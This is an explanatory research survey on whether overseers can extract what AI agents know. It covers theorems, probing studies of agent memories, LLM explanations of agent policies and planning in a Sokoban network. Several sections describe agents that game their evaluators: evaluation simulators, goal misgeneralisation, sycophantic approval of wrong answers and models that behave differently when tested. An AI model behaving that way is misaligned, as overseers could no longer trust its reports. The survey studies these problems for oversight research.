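The proof builds on *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model. The argument recovers the model from the points at which the agent's answer changes. Suppose the readings carry no information about the sun, the agent earns a point for each correct answer, and an experimenter blocks the sun on a known fraction of days. If the agent switches from "sun" to "no sun" when that fraction passes 0.375, it must put the natural chance of sun at 0.8, because (1 −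 0.375) × 0.8 = 0.5. Enough experiments of this kind reveal the whole causal diagram. For an agent that earns slightly less than the maximum reward, the error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

When the observations determine the answer, the correct model gives the true answer a probability of 1. An agent whose model is off by at most 0.3 gives the true answer a probability of at least 0.7 and any other answer at most 0.3, so its best guess is right. The same argument works for any error below 0.5.

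The conditions are fairly strict. Richens and Everitt require a task in which the best policy depends on how the world behaves, and they exclude a negligible set of finely tuned environments where some variable never affects the agent's expected reward. The agent's decision must also have no effect on the part of the world that determines its reward. A weather reporter meets this last condition because its answer does not affect the weather, but a warehouse robot fails it because its reward depends on where it has put the parcels.

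### An evaluator with a predictable weakness

We now add a node $E$ for the evaluator's verdict. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. Because the evaluator could be a person or a program, the counterpart of the human simulator is called the evaluation simulator. It answers with whatever the evaluator believes.

Suppose the evaluator judges sunshine by the thermometer and says "sun" whenever the day is mild. Some mild days are foggy, and the agent can tell which ones from the humidity gauge. On those days the agent's best guess about the weather is "fog", but it expects the evaluator to say "sun". In the proof's terms, the evaluator's mistake is learnable. If 100 of 10,000 training questions fall on mild, foggy days and the evaluator is right about the rest, the honest agent scores 9,900 and the evaluation simulator scores 10,000.

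The second theorem is that when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every shift in training. The honest agent falls 100 points short of that reward, so it is not robustly capable.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator accidentally gives the wrong verdict on about 100 days that nobody could predict, the agent's best guess about the verdict is still the true weather. Both agents can then expect to score 9,900.

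Christiano and colleagues estimated that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, they could tolerate wrong labels at a rate well below one in 10,000. The evaluator in the weather example errs a hundred times as often as one in 10,000. The theorem requires a perfect training score, so it leaves no margin for error. Most developers would be delighted with an agent that scored 99 per cent, but the theorem does not establish whether such an agent is honest.

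### An evaluator that is always right in training

For the case where the developers remove every mistake, the proof gives the example of a network that predicts whether a piece of code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all of which are simple enough for the engineer to get right. Later the network has to judge code written to hide its faults from human readers.

The goal of giving the true answer fits the training data as well as the goal of giving the answer the engineer would give, as with the two reporters in the vault. On the later code, a network trying to give the true answer reports the hidden fault, while one trying to give the engineer's answer reports that the code is fine.

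The impossibility theorem generalises this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make mistakes in at least one situation outside it. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that earn the highest possible reward in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof constructs the unwanted agent. This agent has a correct model of the world, is fully competent under every shift, and aims to match the evaluator. It gets full marks in training, so an indifferent strategy gives no grounds for rejecting it. Outside training it remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. So the network that passes the faulty code may have found the fault. Because the proof requires only that such an agent exist, it also applies to tasks where the agent's actions change the world, which the two earlier theorems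 exclude.

Testing an agent's behaviour after training has a similar limit. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a finite set of tests cannot single out a well-behaved model if models can adapt to signs that they are being tested.

### What the theorem excludes

The theorem shows that even perfect feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty when the developers have no other reason to expect an honest agent rather than a dishonest one. It does not establish that training will produce a dishonest agent, or how often.

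The proof depends mostly on the last condition, indifference. A training strategy is indifferent if, for all its developers know, it could produce either the honest agent or the evaluation simulator. Given indifference, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and the harder step is showing that the evaluation simulator is among the agents with perfect scores. A stronger claim, that no training strategy which depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, leaves out indifference, and the proof doesn't establish it. An algorithm that happened always to settle on the honest agent would be a counterexample, though its developers might never find out that it did.

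Real training probably favors one of the two functions, because networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simpler functions first. This helps if honest translation is the simpler one, but Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to think it may not be.

The proof also assumes that the agent and developers think in terms of the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, so it sets aside ontology mismatch. It further assumes that the evaluator makes its best guess using a correct model of the world. These simplifications don't make the theorem less worrying, because the developers would face more difficulties without them.

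The theorem does not cover methods that use the agent's internals, because the training records it considers contain only behaviour. Christiano and colleagues suggest that, in the easiest case, a researcher might find a single neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room and read it directly. The researcher would still have to rule out that the neuron represents whether a person would think the diamond is there, perhaps by examining how it connects to other neurons.

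Sharing weights with an agent is a less direct way to access what it knows. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer, a language model that shares weights with the assistant it judges. The observer outperformed existing oversight methods on five tasks, and part of its advantage over external methods came from sharing weights. Training the observer also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. But reinforcement learning shaped the observer's answers too, so it could be an evaluation simulator on questions that nobody can check.

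### Training under many grades of oversight

Another approach keeps the feedback on answers and tries to change what the agent learns from it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a plain-language description of how the evaluator will judge it. They vary the evaluator and the label together during training, then deploy the model with a label describing a better evaluator than any used in training. According to a forum post on the method, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, the hypothesis is that models will learn to do whatever scores best under the evaluation described, and will still do so when the description is new.

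At the weather station, developers might label some training days "the evaluator sees only the thermometer" and others "the evaluator sees the thermometer and the humidity gauge". They would then deploy the agent with the label "the evaluator is standing outside". Even if training produces an evaluation simulator, this last label is meant to make it simulate an evaluator who knows the truth.

In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on political responses written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the position behind its response, and none used the label "unbiased". They then used that label on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair asking for opposite sides of one topic. The model treated the two sides evenly in 64.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 49.8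 per cent for a model trained on the same responses without labels and 49.4 per cent for one trained with shuffled labels.

The original model, which had no biased training, scored 82.0 per cent when given the same "unbiased" instruction. So the labels undid a little under half of the damage from the biased data, although the original model also refused to answer more often. Another language model, from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses, did the grading. Harris and colleagues treat the figures only as an indication of the effect's direction.

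In the second experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition, and the model says whether it is correct. The trainers wanted to imitate an evaluator who likes agreement, so they gave each example a suggestibility $s$ and paid the model as follows:

| User's answer | Reward for "You are correct" | Reward for "You are incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

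During training $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label expressed it as a percentage from 33 to 100. At deployment the label was 0 per cent. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 per cent without labels and 47.6 per cent with shuffled ones. Its average accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent without labels. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as it had been before training.

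The reward table makes the success look less surprising. Contradicting a wrong answer earns more than accepting it whenever $s$ is below 1, which was true of half the training examples. A model that could read the label had therefore already been rewarded for telling the truth to less suggestible evaluators, and had learned to do so. The step down to 0 per cent only required it to continue this behaviour. Without a reliable label, the comparison models earned the same on average for either response to a wrong answer, because $s$ averages 1. They did not become more truthful, since the reward gave them no reason to.

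The held-out range was not completely held out, either, because Harris and colleagues used part of it to choose which version of the model to keep. They tested the model every 50 steps at a suggestibility of 0.25, a level that never appeared in the training examples. They could do this because anyone can check a one-digit sum.

None of this takes the method outside the theorem. The reward still depends only on what the developers observe, and the label is one more observation for the agent. Imagine one agent that takes every label at its word, and another that uses the labels only to recognise which of the actual training evaluators it faces. Given an unfamiliar label, the second agent falls back on the most similar evaluator it knows. Both can earn full marks in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce either. (The three failed runs are a different matter, since those models never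 learned to earn the full reward in the first place.)

Harris and colleagues consider the second agent as an objection to their method. They expect models to treat a description as at least partly accurate, because it gives information about an evaluator they are otherwise unsure of, but they say the question deserves more attention. They also concede that a label may describe the feedback badly, and reply that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. Both replies rely on the possibility, which the theorem leaves open, that what a language model has already learned about words such as "unbiased" will lead training to favour the agent that treats labels as accurate.

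The political experiment is some evidence for the bet, because its final label described a standard that no training example had met. Sunshine that nobody measures would be a harder test. Developers can write the label "the evaluator knows whether the sun is shining" without knowing the answer themselves, but they could not check whether the label had worked.

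## Agents in rooms and on control tasks: questioning them with and without their internal state

Experimenters can check every answer an agent gives about a simulated room, because their own program put the furniture there. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) used such rooms in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* to find out which facts an agent learns when its reward never depends on stating them.

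### A room of coloured objects

The room is L-shaped and holds up to 20 objects, which the program draws at random from 50 kinds (chairs, teddies, bathtubs, helicopters) and 10 colours. The agent sees a first-person image of the room, 96 by 72 pixels, and can walk, turn and pick things up. It earns one point for each object it visits for the first time. Once it has visited them all, it can earn a point for each object again. The episode ends after 30 seconds, or 900 steps.

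One part of the agent's network compresses each image and passes the result to an LSTM, a kind of network that carries a memory from step to step. The LSTM's state $h_t$ is the agent's only record of what it saw earlier.

Das and colleagues compared three agents built this way. The plain LSTM agent learns from reward alone. The other two also learn to predict the future, using an extra network that starts from $h_t$, receives the agent's subsequent actions, and runs up to 16 steps ahead. In CPC|A (action-conditional contrastive predictive coding), this network learns to distinguish the image that actually came next from images of other episodes. In SimCore, it learns to predict the image itself, pixel by pixel. Both prediction tasks shape what the agent's memory stores.

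To question an agent, the researchers attached a decoder, a second LSTM that starts from a copy of $h_t$, reads an English question and picks a one-word answer. If $x$ is the question and $y$ the true answer, training adjusts the decoder's weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$-\log q_\phi(y \mid x, \mathrm{sg}(h_t)),$$

where $q_\phi$ is the probability that the decoder gives to an answer. The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient". It means that training treats $h_t$ as fixed, so the decoder learns to read the agent's memory but cannot change what the agent puts there. The decoder is therefore a probe that also takes a question as input, which lets one network cover many kinds of fact. The score depends on its answer at the last step of the episode. By then the object in question may be long out of sight, and the decoder can succeed only if the agent's memory has kept it.

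Two agents served as comparisons. One received blank images, so its decoder had only the question to work from, and its accuracy shows how many answers can be guessed. The other had no stop gradient, so training on the questions also changed the agent.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine question types, with an example of each, and for all nine together:

| Question | Question alone | Plain LSTM | CPC agent | SimCore | Agent trained on the questions |
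|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the green object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the colour of the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| What is the colour of the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| All nine types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

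All three agents visited every object more than once, so they had seen enough to answer. The two predictive agents collected the most reward, but on the shape question CPC|A did hardly better than the decoder without access to an agent's internal state, while SimCore reached 72 per cent. An overseer could not have told from reward alone that only SimCore held facts the decoder could extract. The pattern was the same in a second simulator, DeepMind Lab, with a different room, fewer kinds of object and the same training settings.

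SimCore's overall score is within 3 points of that of the agent trained on the questions, but its score on shapes is 24 points lower. The trained agent's scores are not a true upper limit, since on "Is there a cushion?" it scored below the decoder that had only the question. Das and colleagues suggest that the agent may have faced trade-offs in learning to explore and to answer several kinds of question at once.

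These figures don't measure an elicitation gap, because no overseer watched the agents. The 68-point difference between SimCore and the question alone is an advantage over a reader who has seen nothing. A person who had watched the same 30 seconds of video could probably have named the green object too. The experiment shows that an agent's memory can hold readable facts that its actions don't reveal, but it didn't test whether an overseer with a video would have missed them.

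The decoder's labels also made its task easier. They came from the program that furnished the room, so they contained none of the human mistakes that favour a human simulator.

### Missing facts, or facts in another form?

To find out whether the failures came from missing information or from a decoder that couldn't extract it, Das and colleagues varied the decoder's depth, the number of steps it computes before it answers. With SimCore, accuracy rose as the depth increased from 1 to 12 and fell beyond that, while with the plain LSTM agent it stayed at chance at every depth. They concluded that the LSTM agent's memory lacked useful information and that a bigger decoder would not have helped.

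That seems right for the plain LSTM. Its reward depends on where the objects are and which ones it has visited, and a blue teddy earns the same reward as a red one. SimCore, by contrast, has to predict what the room will look like when the agent turns round, which it can do well only if it remembers the colours and shapes behind the agent.

CPC|A is more puzzling. In an appendix, the researchers describe a different decoder that reconstructed a top-down view of the room from the agent's memory. It did better with CPC|A than with the plain LSTM, so CPC|A had stored something about the room that the plain agent had not. But none of the CPC|A variants they tried answered questions better than chance. The reconstruction might have improved because the memory kept better track of the walls and the agent's own position, which would not help to name the green object. Or the memory may have contained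 the objects in a form that the question decoder could not use. The depth test might have helped to decide between these explanations, but Das and colleagues ran it only on SimCore and the plain LSTM.

The answers for CPC|A may be at chance because it learns by telling the next image from images of other rooms, which only requires remembering a few distinctive features of the present room. But the answers stayed at chance when the researchers took the wrong images from the same episode, where features of the room as a whole help less.

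There is a theoretical reason to doubt that the question "Is the fact in the agent's memory?" always has a sharp answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, considered BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into lists of numbers. If no two sentences produce the same numbers, one can in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence did. A similar argument might apply to an agent. If any two walks through any two rooms leave even slightly different numbers in its memory, an unlimited decoder could recover the colour of every object the agent saw, even in the plain LSTM.

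So the agents may differ less in what their memories contain than in how easily a decoder with limited size and training can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues note that this "ease of extraction" still needs a formal definition. Until it has one, a claim that an agent lacks a fact applies only to the decoders researchers have tried.

### When the decoder does the work

The opposite mistake is to credit the agent with something the decoder computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines the same problem in probes that tell nouns from verbs using the activations of ELMo, a language model. A powerful probe could do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual part of speech, even if ELMo had learned no grammar.

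Their check is a control task. They assign every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

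A linear probe, the simplest kind, scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe can memorise almost any labelling, so its score on the real task, though slightly higher, is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the probe still scored 97.2 on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

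Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind this. They want to know how much information the activations $R$ carry about a property $T$, which is the mutual information $I(T;R)$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ before anyone looks at the activations, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound, which means that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view there is no difference between learning the task and finding the structure. As a baseline they throw away part of the activations, keeping only which word it is, and ask how much the rest adds. For parts of speech, BERT's full activations gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of eleven languages.

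Control tasks also have a practical weakness, which is that accuracy on them depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random weights. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

Which side is right depends on what the probe is for. An overseer who wants to know whether the green object is a chair only needs answers that are right in new rooms, even if the decoder did the last step of working them out. Someone who claims that the agent itself represents the number of blue objects also needs to know whether the agent or the decoder did that step.

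Hewitt and Liang worried that a decoder could simply memorise the label for each word, since a word like "cat" is a noun in nearly every sentence. Das and colleagues did not run a control task with random labels, but their rooms rule out this kind of memorising. The program furnishes each room anew, so the green object can be a chair in one room and a boat in the next, and no decoder, however large, can memorise the answers in advance. The decoder that had only the question got the shape right 4 per cent of the time.

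The decoder can still compute things from what it reads. Suppose SimCore's memory holds separate traces of three blue objects and the decoder counts them. The score of 57 per cent on counting colours would then mean that the memory contained the information needed to count, but the agent might never have computed a number. A control task could measure how much the decoder can compute by itself. The experimenters would assign a random answer to each of the 500 combinations of colour and shape, such as "soap" for a green chair and "train" for a blue chair. A decoder that did well at this would be able to learn hundreds of arbitrary rules in addition to reading the agent's memory.

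Das and colleagues tested the decoder on combinations of colour and shape left out of its training. For example, the training might include a blue car and a green table but no blue table. The decoder with SimCore's memory scored well above chance on the new combinations, though somewhat lower than on those it was trained on. It had evidently learned to handle colour and shape separately. The researchers think the agent's memory may separate them too, but call the evidence for that circumstantial.

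### Language models that see only behaviour

Most overseers will lack a decoder attached to the agent's memory but may well have a log of what it did. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave such logs to three language models: GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The paper reports about 2,000 queries and counts seven tasks, although its list has eight. In one task, MountainCar, a car at the bottom of a valley has to drive back and forth to build enough momentum to climb the hill on the right. In other tasks, agents swing up a pendulum, land a spacecraft or push blocks with a robot arm.

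Each prompt describes the task and its rewards, gives the equations of motion, and lists the most recent states, actions and rewards. The model then has to reason step by step and answer one of four questions. Two are about which action the agent will take in the next state and which action it took between two given states. The other two are about what will happen in the world after a given action and what the state was before it. For continuous quantities such as speed, the model only has to say whether each rises, falls or stays the same.

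The average scores, in per cent, were highest for the agent's next action in MountainCar. These are for prompts that numbered the steps of the log:

| Task and question | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, next action | 81.5 | 68.6 | 87.1 |
| MountainCar, next state | 37.4 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| Acrobot (a two-part swinging arm), next action | 46.4 | 45.0 | 64.7 |
| Acrobot, next state | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
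| Pendulum, next action | 17.5 | 3.5 | 12.4 |
| Pendulum, next state | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

MountainCar and Acrobot each have three possible actions, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The models did better, so they had learned something from the log. It is hard to say how much, because a car that is building up momentum pushes the same way for many steps, and a rule that repeated the car's last action might also do well.

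The results for the next state are odder, because the models had everything they needed. For MountainCar the prompt gave the equations

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1},$$

where $x$ is the car's position, $v$ its velocity, and $a$ is 0 for pushing left, 1 for not pushing and 2 for pushing right. If the car stands still at $x = -0.5$ and pushes right, its new velocity is about 0.001 − 0.00018 = 0.00082. Velocity and position both rise. Anyone with a pocket calculator could get this right, but the best of the three models managed about 41 per cent. In Acrobot a state has six numbers, and the scores near zero suggest that an answer counted only if it had all six directions right.

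Lu and colleagues reviewed the models' reasoning about 50 steps of MountainCar and found some recurring mistakes. The models treated overshooting the goal as a problem, though it doesn't matter in this task, and they overlooked minus signs. Some interpreted "action 0" as doing nothing when the prompt defined it as pushing left.

Lu and colleagues asked the models to judge whether a proposed action was the agent's next one, and marked their answers against both the agent's actual choice and a human reviewer's opinion. GPT-3.5 scored 67 per cent against the agent's choices and 60 per cent against the reviewer's opinion. The two standards differ partly because the agent sometimes acted illogically and the reviewer marked those actions as wrong. An observer who predicts what a sensible driver would do will misjudge the agent whenever it does something else. The models seem to have relied on such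 expectations too, since their scores fell on most measures when the researchers removed the task description but kept all the numbers.

This test was easier than the room in one way. The log gave the models the same measurements that the agents received, so no fact about the world was hidden from them, but they did not have the policy. Nobody probed the agents' activations, so the study does not show how much better a reader with access to them would have done.

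### What newer models have done

Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a 2026 language model would interpret the same logs. The arithmetic, at least, should be much less of an obstacle for a newer model.

In a more recent test, *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read a history of events, predict what an individual would do next, and then continue as if that prediction were fact. The models typically made at least one error in a sequence. The test concerns people's mental states, though, and the paper used it to compare these models with a system it proposes.

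Other researchers have trained language models to predict what an environment will do, the question on which Lu's three models did worst. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this for a text-based household game and for customer service. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model with similar training had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages. It correctly predicted that changing one group of settings would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it applies those settings, so it changed the right ones instead. These models predict the consequences of their own actions, and doing that well does not mean they can model another agent's policy.

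### Explanations from a decision tree

An overseer usually wants to know why an agent acted, as well as what it will do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree, a simpler model that chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent. Training alternates between the agent's runs and the tree's, so the tree also learns what the agent would do in situations that the tree reaches through its mistakes. To explain an action, they follow the tree's tests from top to bottom for that situation and write them out in words, which a language model turns into an explanation.

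The test took place in a simulated disaster, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims. Some engineers remove any rubble as soon as they find it, while others explore every room first. Sometimes both kinds take the same next step and can be told apart only by the step after that.

When the engineer or medic was an agent that explores first, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90 per cent of these ambiguous situations when given the path through the tree, and in none when given a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead. With only the sample, it assumed that anyone in a disaster would attend to rubble and victims straight away. Each figure is based on 20 cases, and even with the path GPT-4 named the agent's exact goal only 35 per cent of the time. When agents that clear rubble first were about to finish a task, GPT-4 predicted their next action correctly in 40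 per cent of cases from the path and in 75 per cent from past behaviour, because the path covers only the tests that matter for the current action.

Twenty-nine people then tried to predict the agent's next move. They did significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with those based on past behaviour, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. But they did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on past behaviour. Some participants noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts.

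Zhang and colleagues used policies that followed hand-written rules, so they knew the agents' reasons and could check whether an explanation was right. A tree of yes-or-no tests is a natural description of such an agent. But a trained network may have no such rules, and a tree can closely imitate its actions while arriving at them in a different way. They warn that nothing guarantees the explanation matches the agent's actual decision process.

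*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) leaves out the tree and summarises a whole policy at once. A program describes 50 episodes in words, and GPT-4-turbo summarises all the descriptions. For an agent that unlocks doors, the summary noted that it turns towards the nearest key or door once it has found one, suggesting a simple rule of keeping the distance short. The summaries agreed substantially with those of six experts, and users preferred them to video clips of the agent. Even when a summary accurately describes what an agent tends to do, though, the rule it suggests is still a guess.

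### Rewarding an explanation for being useful

A language model can also learn to explain. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, trained one with reinforcement learning on several tasks, among them battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The explainer sees the events that led up to an agent's decision, but not the decision, and writes out the reasoning behind it. Other language models then read the text and estimate how likely each possible decision is. If $c$ is the context, $a$ the agent's actual decision and $y_i$ the $i$-th sentence of the explanation, that sentence earns roughly

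$$r_i = p(a \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_i) - p(a \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A sentence that makes the true decision look more likely gets a positive reward. Language models' estimates are a noisy substitute for human readers' judgments, so Yang and colleagues train another network on those estimates to supply the actual rewards.

On the StarCraft battles, GPT-4o could infer the agent's decision from 76.4 per cent of the trained model's explanations. When the model was trained on rewards taken directly from the stand-in readers, the figure was 64.0 per cent. For o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model without such training, it was 45.5 per cent. When the researchers blanked out every explicit mention of the decision, accuracy fell only to 74.3 per cent, so the explainer had not simply learned to state its guess.

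The trouble is in what the reward measures. When we add up the rewards for all $n$ sentences, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i = p(a \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_n) - p(a \mid c).$$

The total depends only on how far the explanation moves a reader towards the right decision. A bonus for explanations that lead to the right answer has a similar effect, and neither the total nor the bonus depends on anything inside the agent. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, their rewards stay close to those human readers would have given. This guarantees agreement with human judgement, which a human simulator also offers.

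Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at a certain doorway out of reflex, and the explainer writes that someone may be standing behind the door. Readers will correctly predict that the robot brakes, so the explanation will get a perfect score, even though the robot's network has never estimated whether anyone is there. The decision tree has the same problem. If it tests for the doorway, it fits the log equally well whether the robot brakes because of the doorway or because of a shadow that always falls there. The owners could find out which by removing the shadow or moving it to open floor, but only if they had already thought of the shadow. The alternative is to look at the activations, as Das and colleagues did with a decoder, and as others have since done with language models that read the activations of a chess network or of another language model.

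## Plans found inside Sokoban and chess networks

The decoder in the simulated rooms recovered facts about what an agent had already seen. An overseer who has to approve a plan also needs facts about the future, such as which piece a chess agent is about to give away, or where the boxes will end up in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers have looked for such facts in networks that play these games but were not trained to describe a plan.

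### A theorem about agents with many goals

Theory gives a reason to expect capable agents to contain this kind of knowledge. Richens and Everitt's theorem, which underlies the weather-reporter proof, infers a causal model from an agent's ability to cope with changes to its environment, but it does not cover agents that earn reward by changing the environment, such as one that pushes boxes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that do act on their environment. Its proof varies the agent's goal instead of the environment.

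The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A world model here means a table of these probabilities. The agent sees the whole state, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. A goal is a list of conditions to meet in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then at the next step turn on the dishwasher", and it may offer alternatives. The length of the list is the goal's depth. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth $n$, meaning its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

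Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each entry in the table, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 101, the estimate for an event that happens half the time is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. Agents that fail less often or manage longer goals must have learned more accurate models.

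The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose we want to know how likely a warehouse robot is to open a sticky drawer with a single pull. We give the robot the goal of either pressing a red button and then getting at most $r$ successes in ten pulls, or pressing a blue button and then getting more than $r$. The robot presses the button for whichever result is more likely. If a pull works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so at $r = 6$ the robot presses blue. The chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so at $r = 7$ it presses red. If a perfect agent switches from blue to red between $r = 6$ and $r = 7$, a pull must work between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With a thousand pulls in the goal, the range shrinks to about a tenth of a percentage point. The robot doesn't have to pull the drawer, because its first button press shows which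 result it considers more likely.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which widens the range. This matters most for rare events. If an accident follows an action once in a thousand times, the bound for the agent above allows an error of almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability. That agent could have learned nothing about the accident and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of the probabilities.

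Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with depth at roughly the rate the theorem gives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments the agent can only partly observe. The extended proof also requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals.

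### Why the overseer is no better off

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help people supervise agents that know more than they do, because it guarantees that people can extract an accurate model from any sufficiently capable agent. But the guarantee covers less than an overseer needs. To find out whether a shelf will fall, the experimenter has to give the robot a goal that mentions the falling shelf, so the experimenter must already have the concept and the robot must accept it as part of a goal. The procedure produces a table of single steps that leaves out the plan the robot is following, and with a realistic number of states nobody could fill the table in.

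The theorem also does not show how the agent stores what it knows. A lookup table listing the best first action for every goal would satisfy it without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. They add that the activations must also encode the model, because the policy is computed from them, but a decoder of limited size may be unable to extract it.

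The theorem does not strictly apply to Sokoban or chess, because some positions cannot be reached from others. A box pushed into a corner never comes out, and a captured piece never returns. Each network also has a single goal, and researchers cannot offer it a red and a blue button. They have had to look inside these networks to find out what they have learned.

### The Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that learned from reward alone, without a separate world model. The board is 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. It cannot pull a box or push two at once, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable many moves before time runs out. The agent gains 1 point when a box moves onto a target, loses 1 point when a box moves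 off one, and earns 10 points for covering all four. It loses 0.01 points per step.

The agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers of memory, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates its memory three times. In each update, or tick, information passes between neighbouring squares, and every square also receives a summary of the whole layer. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen before.

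Researchers already suspected that agents of this type plan, because they solve more levels when they have to stand still for a few steps before they start. But extra computation might also help an agent that relies on well-trained habits. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for evidence of each of these three steps.

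### Reading the plan square by square

The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no such push was coming, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

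The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers for the square in question, and have 160 adjustable weights. Since most squares see no further pushes, a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy, so Bush and colleagues reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. These are the ranges over the four directions, for the agent's middle layer and for probes of the same kind that read the board itself:

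| Prediction | Squares read | Agent's memory | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next box push | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
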